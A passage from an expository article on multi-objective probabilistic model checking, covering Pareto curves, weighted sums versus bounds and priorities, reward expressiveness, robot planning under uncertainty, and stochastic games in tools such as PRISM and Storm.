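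Simulation gives no upper bound in finite time, because an unsampled strategy might always be better. It therefore has no equivalent of the 2012 algorithm's bounding lines, and the quality of its curves varied. D'Argenio and colleagues measure quality by how much the curve found must be scaled to cover the true one, so a factor of 1 is perfect. On a treasure-hunting model with 26.1 million states, where the exact tools ran for more than an hour, sampling took at most 28 seconds and came within a factor of 1.71 to 3.08, depending on the settings. On a model of carrying breakable bottles, with 40.6 million states, the factor was between 43.5 and 117.

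The exact tools also failed to solve a model with six objectives and only 317 states within an hour, while sampling took between 10 seconds and 8.4 minutes and came within a factor of 1.42. This bears on the exponential worst case, since it shows that many objectives can be a greater obstacle than many states. Weighted sums were less useful for sampling, because a simulation estimates all the objectives at once and doesn't need to merge them into one score. A sampling variant that discards poor strategies and draws new ones gave the best curve on 28 of 37 benchmark instances, against 4 for the variant that follows the 2012 approach.

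Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, compute the curve without approximation. Their objectives are average costs per step over an unlimited run, rather than the totals used in the 2012 paper. They show that each corner of the curve corresponds to a deterministic strategy, and that the strategies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in exactly one state. A formula gives the mixture of these two strategies for any point on the edge between them. In their application, estimating the state of a remote system, every corner corresponds to a simple threshold rule, and the exact curve can be obtained without solving any MDP. An exact method must still list every corner, so it does not help when there are exponentially many.

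Other researchers have built on the Pareto curve. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) lists a method by Robinson and Su for planning tasks among several agents, which finds the achievable point nearest to an unachievable target. It also lists work by Watanabe and colleagues that uses Pareto curves to verify a model component by component. At the same 2026 symposium as the paper on sound tools, Schröer and Katoen presented a way to reason about many quantities in a probabilistic program by adding a reward-collecting command to the programming language.

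### What the tools support

In PRISM, value iteration is now the default method for multi-objective queries. The linear program is still available, but it supports neither deadlines nor Pareto queries. Multi-objective queries work only with the engine that stores the model's transitions in a sparse matrix, not with the symbolic engine, which can compress very regular models. Rewards must be attached to actions rather than states, and PRISM computes values only for a single initial state.

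Storm supports the same `multi` queries. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate them in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* on a cooperative children's game where players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the players ignore winning, they can make the game last 22.3 rounds on average. The multi-objective query finds the maximum expected number of rounds among strategies that win with probability at least 0.6, which is less than 22.3. Storm can also return the strategy that achieves a result, though not yet for every type of property.

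## Specifying what an agent should optimise

An engineer with conflicting objectives must decide how to state them before any algorithm can run. A weighted sum merges them into one score. A numerical query bounds some objectives and optimises another. A strict priority order optimises the most important objective first and uses the others only to break ties. Alternatively, the engineer can compute the Pareto curve and let a person choose a point on it.

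### Weights and bounds

The two-job machine shows how different the results can be. If $F$ is the expected number of fast runs, the expected time is $6-1.7F$ and the expected energy is $20+11F$. $F$ ranges from 0, when the machine runs both jobs slowly, to 20/9, when it runs both fast until they are done. The whole trade-off curve is therefore one straight line. With a weight of $w$ on energy, the score to minimise is

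$$(6-1.7F)+w(20+11F)=6+20w+(11w-1.7)F$$

If $w$ is above 17/110 (about 0.155), every fast run makes the score worse, so the best strategy is to make every run slow. Below 17/110, the best strategy is to make every run fast. At exactly 17/110, every strategy has the same score.

| Specification | Strategy selected | Expected time | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise time + 0.1 × energy | Both jobs fast | 2.22 | 44.4 |
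| Minimise time + 0.2 × energy | Both jobs slow | 6 | 20 |
| Minimise time + 17/110 × energy | Any | 2.22 to 6 | 20 to 44.4 |
| Minimise time with energy at most 30 | A randomised strategy | 4.45 | 30 |
| Minimise energy, then time | Both jobs slow | 6 | 20 |

No weight makes the strategy chosen under the energy limit of 30 the only optimal one. If an engineer slowly raises the weight, the expected energy jumps from 44.4 to 20.

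Weights are also sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the engineer chooses a weight of 0.14, which selects all fast, but fast runs actually fail with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Running a job fast then saves 1.75 units of time and uses 15 extra units of energy, so the break-even weight falls to about 0.117 and a weight of 0.14 selects all slow. Under the energy limit of 30, the correction only raises the least expected time from 4.45 to 4.83. Bounds, however, may be impossible to meet. No strategy uses less than 20 units of energy, so none can meet a limit of 19, whereas a weighted sum always has a best strategy here.

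The main defence of weighted sums is that every corner of a Pareto curve is optimal for some weights. In Etessami and colleagues' example with three actions, the corner (0.5, 0.5) is the best point for any weight on target 1 between 3/8 and 5/6, so the engineer doesn't need to choose the weight precisely. Forejt and colleagues' algorithm reaches every other point by mixing corners. If the curve has many corners, some weight will select a point close to the one the engineer wants. The machine is an extreme case because its curve has only two corners, at opposite ends.

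### What a single reward can express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, usually a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, investigate which multi-objective tasks such a reward can express. They count a task as expressed if the reward ranks all strategies in the same order as the task does. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the objectives would also give that order. Apart from degenerate cases, such as a limit that every strategy meets, no single reward can express the task of optimising one objective while keeping another within a bound, or of pursuing objectives in strict order of priority. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individual preferences into group preferences.

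The machine example also shows that maximising a single expected reward can't always express a preference that involves a bound. An engineer who wants to stay within 30 units of energy and then minimise time prefers the earlier coin toss between two plans to either plan alone, because running both jobs slowly takes longer and running only the first job fast breaks the limit. But the expected reward of the toss is an average of the two plans' expected rewards, so it can't be higher than both, even if the reward depends on the whole run.

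A weighted sum can have the same best strategy as a strict priority and still rank the other strategies differently. In the three-action example, the first action is best under both a strict priority for target 1 and a weighted sum with a weight of 0.9 on target 1. The third action achieves (0.5, 0.5), while a strategy that takes the first action with probability 0.85 and the second otherwise achieves (0.51, 0.12). The strict priority ranks this mixture above the third action because 0.51 is more than 0.5, but the weighted sum ranks it below, with a score of 0.471 against 0.5.

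Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank inferior strategies correctly, as well as making the best one optimal, because learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments. This matters less in model checking, where the algorithm can compute a strategy that is optimal or very close to it. A looser definition would only require the reward to make one desired strategy optimal, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a reward always exists if the strategy is deterministic and memoryless. But even the looser definition doesn't help with the energy limit of 30. If a reward makes a randomised strategy optimal, each action that the strategy may take must be equally good, so some deterministic strategy is also optimal.

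Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". No ordinary reward expresses this instruction in every environment. One exists for any single known environment, but someone would have to work out from which states the agent can return. A model checker can work this out itself because it has the model. In *PRISM-games* (2017), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche give an example in which one robot must ensure a probability below 0.01 of reaching a state from which another robot can no longer guarantee avoiding hazards with probability at least 0.95.

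Agents may still be able to learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms for strict priorities and for bounds, which keep the rewards separate instead of merging them.

### Robots that may not finish their tasks

Strict priorities proved useful for mobile robots in a series of papers from 2014 to 2019 by Bruno Lacerda, Parker, Nick Hawes and colleagues. A robot in a building full of people may be unable to finish a task, and maximising the probability of success doesn't determine what it should do in that case. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) proposed that the robot first maximise the probability of finishing the task, then maximise its progress towards finishing, and then minimise the time taken (or another chosen quantity).

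In his 2019 talk, Parker gave the example of a robot that must reach room 1 without first entering zone 3, and visit rooms 4 and 5. An automaton keeps track of how much of the task remains, and the robot earns a progress reward whenever it gets closer to completion. The method then runs three queries, which look like this in simplified notation:

`p = Pmax=? [ task ]`

`r = multi(R{"progress"}max=? [ C ], P>=p [ task ])`

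`multi(R{"time"}min=? [ task ], P>=p [ task ], R{"progress"}>=r [ C ])`

The result of each query becomes a bound in the next, so the robot cannot give up any probability of success for more progress, or any progress for speed. This can be too strict. The robot will choose an hour-long route that succeeds with probability 0.991 over a five-minute route that succeeds with probability 0.990. An engineer can loosen the bound by replacing `p` in the later queries with a slightly lower number.

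The third query minimises the average time, but people who rely on a robot may want a guarantee, such as a probability above 0.99 of finishing within five minutes. Computing such guarantees is slower, because the strategy may have to depend on how much time has passed. *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) presents a two-step method for robots that also have "soft" goals, which they should achieve if possible. The method first explores the Pareto curve between expected time and the soft goals on a coarse model without detailed timing. It then uses the strategies found to prune a more detailed model, on which it computes the time-dependent strategy and its guarantee. Parker reported significant gains in scalability. However, the pruning may remove strategies that are more likely to meet a deadline,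 since these are not always the ones with the lowest expected time.

The robots used this kind of planning outside the laboratory. In his talk, Parker mentions hundreds of hours of autonomous deployment and shows a site of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, which was part of the STRANDS project. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the project's robots worked in offices and care homes and reran multi-objective model checking as the map of the environment changed. The hours Parker mentions are for the whole planning system, so they don't show how much the multi-objective part contributed.

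### Leaving the choice to a person

A Pareto curve lets an engineer compare trade-offs before deciding how much energy to use to avoid a collision. The 2022 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduces one for a mobile robot that follows a fixed route and can use different localisation strategies to estimate its position. The curve's three axes are collision avoidance, reaching the target and energy consumption. It shows how much safety would be lost for a given energy saving.

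Some goals are of little use when only partly met, so the choice is which of them to satisfy. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer et al., 2026), which Parker co-authored, shows how to compute which sets of goals an agent can guarantee however its environment behaves. In an example with three goals, it can guarantee goals 1 and 2, or goals 2 and 3, but not all three. The paper describes these largest possible sets as a discrete counterpart of the Pareto curve.

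Checking every set of goals separately would take too long, since 17 goals have 131,072 subsets. Weinhuber and colleagues cover all the sets in a single computation, using the fact that an agent that can guarantee a set of goals can also guarantee any subset of it. On a robot navigation problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states, the method took 1,003 seconds, compared with 2,813 for a baseline that checks sets one at a time. It was up to 100 times faster on some other problems. The method does not yet weight goals by importance or handle probabilities, but Weinhuber and colleagues plan to add both.

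### When the environment is an opponent

In an MDP, everything outside the controller follows known probabilities. Other drivers or attackers may not, and a cautious engineer will want a strategy that works whatever they do. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, models such situations as stochastic games, in which the controller chooses the action in some states and an opponent chooses in others. With a multi-objective query, a user can check whether one robot can both keep its expected energy use below a limit and complete a given expected number of tasks, whatever two other robots do.

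The algorithm no longer optimises one weighted sum at a time. For every state, it stores the whole region of points that the controller can achieve from there, and updates these regions backwards:

- Where the controller chooses, the new region contains the regions of all the possible next states and every mixture of their points.
- Where the opponent chooses, it contains only the points that all those regions share, because the opponent may pick any of them.
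- Where chance decides, it is the average of the regions, weighted by probability.

The resulting strategy stores a point that it still has to achieve. After each move, it picks a new point at random, with probabilities that make the average high enough. Deterministic strategies may need infinite memory to do as well.

This takes a lot of computation. Chen, Forejt and colleagues proved in 2013 that deciding whether the controller has a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard in general, so an algorithm is unlikely to be fast in every case. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche report that PRISM-games took 1,055 seconds to solve a single-objective game with 6.2 million states. On the same computer, it took 1,968 seconds to solve a game with three objectives and only 1,527 states. For objectives about total rewards, the tool also requires that the game end with probability 1 whatever the players do.

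That smaller game comes from *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, a 2013 paper on urban driving by Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which Parker did not co-write. It models a car driving through English villages, using real map data. On each stretch of road, chance determines which hazards are possible, the opponent picks one of them, and the car chooses a reaction. If a pedestrian appears, for example, braking leads to an accident with probability 0.01, changing lane with 0.03 and honking with 0.04. The car's objectives are to reach a destination, avoid accidents and drive on good roads.

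Chen and colleagues constructed strategies for a car to reach its destination with probability at least 0.7, avoid accidents with probability at least 0.7 and achieve an expected road quality of at least 6. In the village of Islip, the car sometimes took roads that did not lead towards the destination. Chen and colleagues explain that the strategy balances the three objectives and doesn't treat reaching the destination as a hard constraint. Their measure of road quality may also have contributed. Each road earns a reward equal to its quality multiplied by its length, so a detour along good roads increases the trip's total reward. An engineer who wanted a pleasant route without favouring longer ones would need a different reward, such as average quality per kilometre.

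This approach also relies on the engineer to choose suitable bounds. A strategy that has an accident in 30% of trips meets the safety requirement in this study, and an achievability query does not favour a safer one. To get a safer strategy, the engineer would have to raise the bound or maximise the probability of avoiding accidents.

### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee in this work applies to the model, so it may not hold if the model is slightly wrong. In the machine example, if fast runs fail with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the linear program's strategy has an expected energy use of 32 units, above the limit of 30.

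One solution is to use an interval MDP, which gives a range for each uncertain probability, and require the guarantee to hold across the whole range. The guarantee still depends on each range containing the true probability. The 2022 survey notes that researchers have extended interval MDPs to multi-objective queries. If the machine's failure probability is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the controller can make one random choice, running the first job fast with probability 2/3. The expected energy is then between 28.1 and 30, and the expected time is between 4.74 and 4.83. This is up to 0.4 units longer than the 4.45 that was possible when the failure probability was known to be 0.1.

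*Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) uses models based on data to estimate the probability that a mobile robot will navigate successfully at a given time of day. The robot's map consists of places and the connections between them, which keeps the model small. A guarantee from this model depends on the estimates, which are the only part of it that reflects the details of the robot's movement. The poster for the paper lists uncertain models as further work.

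A robot may also be unable to determine its exact state, for example because its sensors are unreliable. Partially observable MDPs can represent this, but according to the 2022 survey, no algorithm can solve their main verification problems in general, so tools compute approximations or limit the strategy's memory.

Systems that include machine learning are harder still to verify, because there may be no model of the learned part that a model checker can use. The 2025 survey lists integrating learned components as a challenge, and describes a 2024 framework by Calinescu and colleagues for controllers that rely on deep learning for perception. They include the learned component's uncertainty in the model of the whole system, and have applied the framework to mobile robots and to a system that manages driver attentiveness in cars with shared control.
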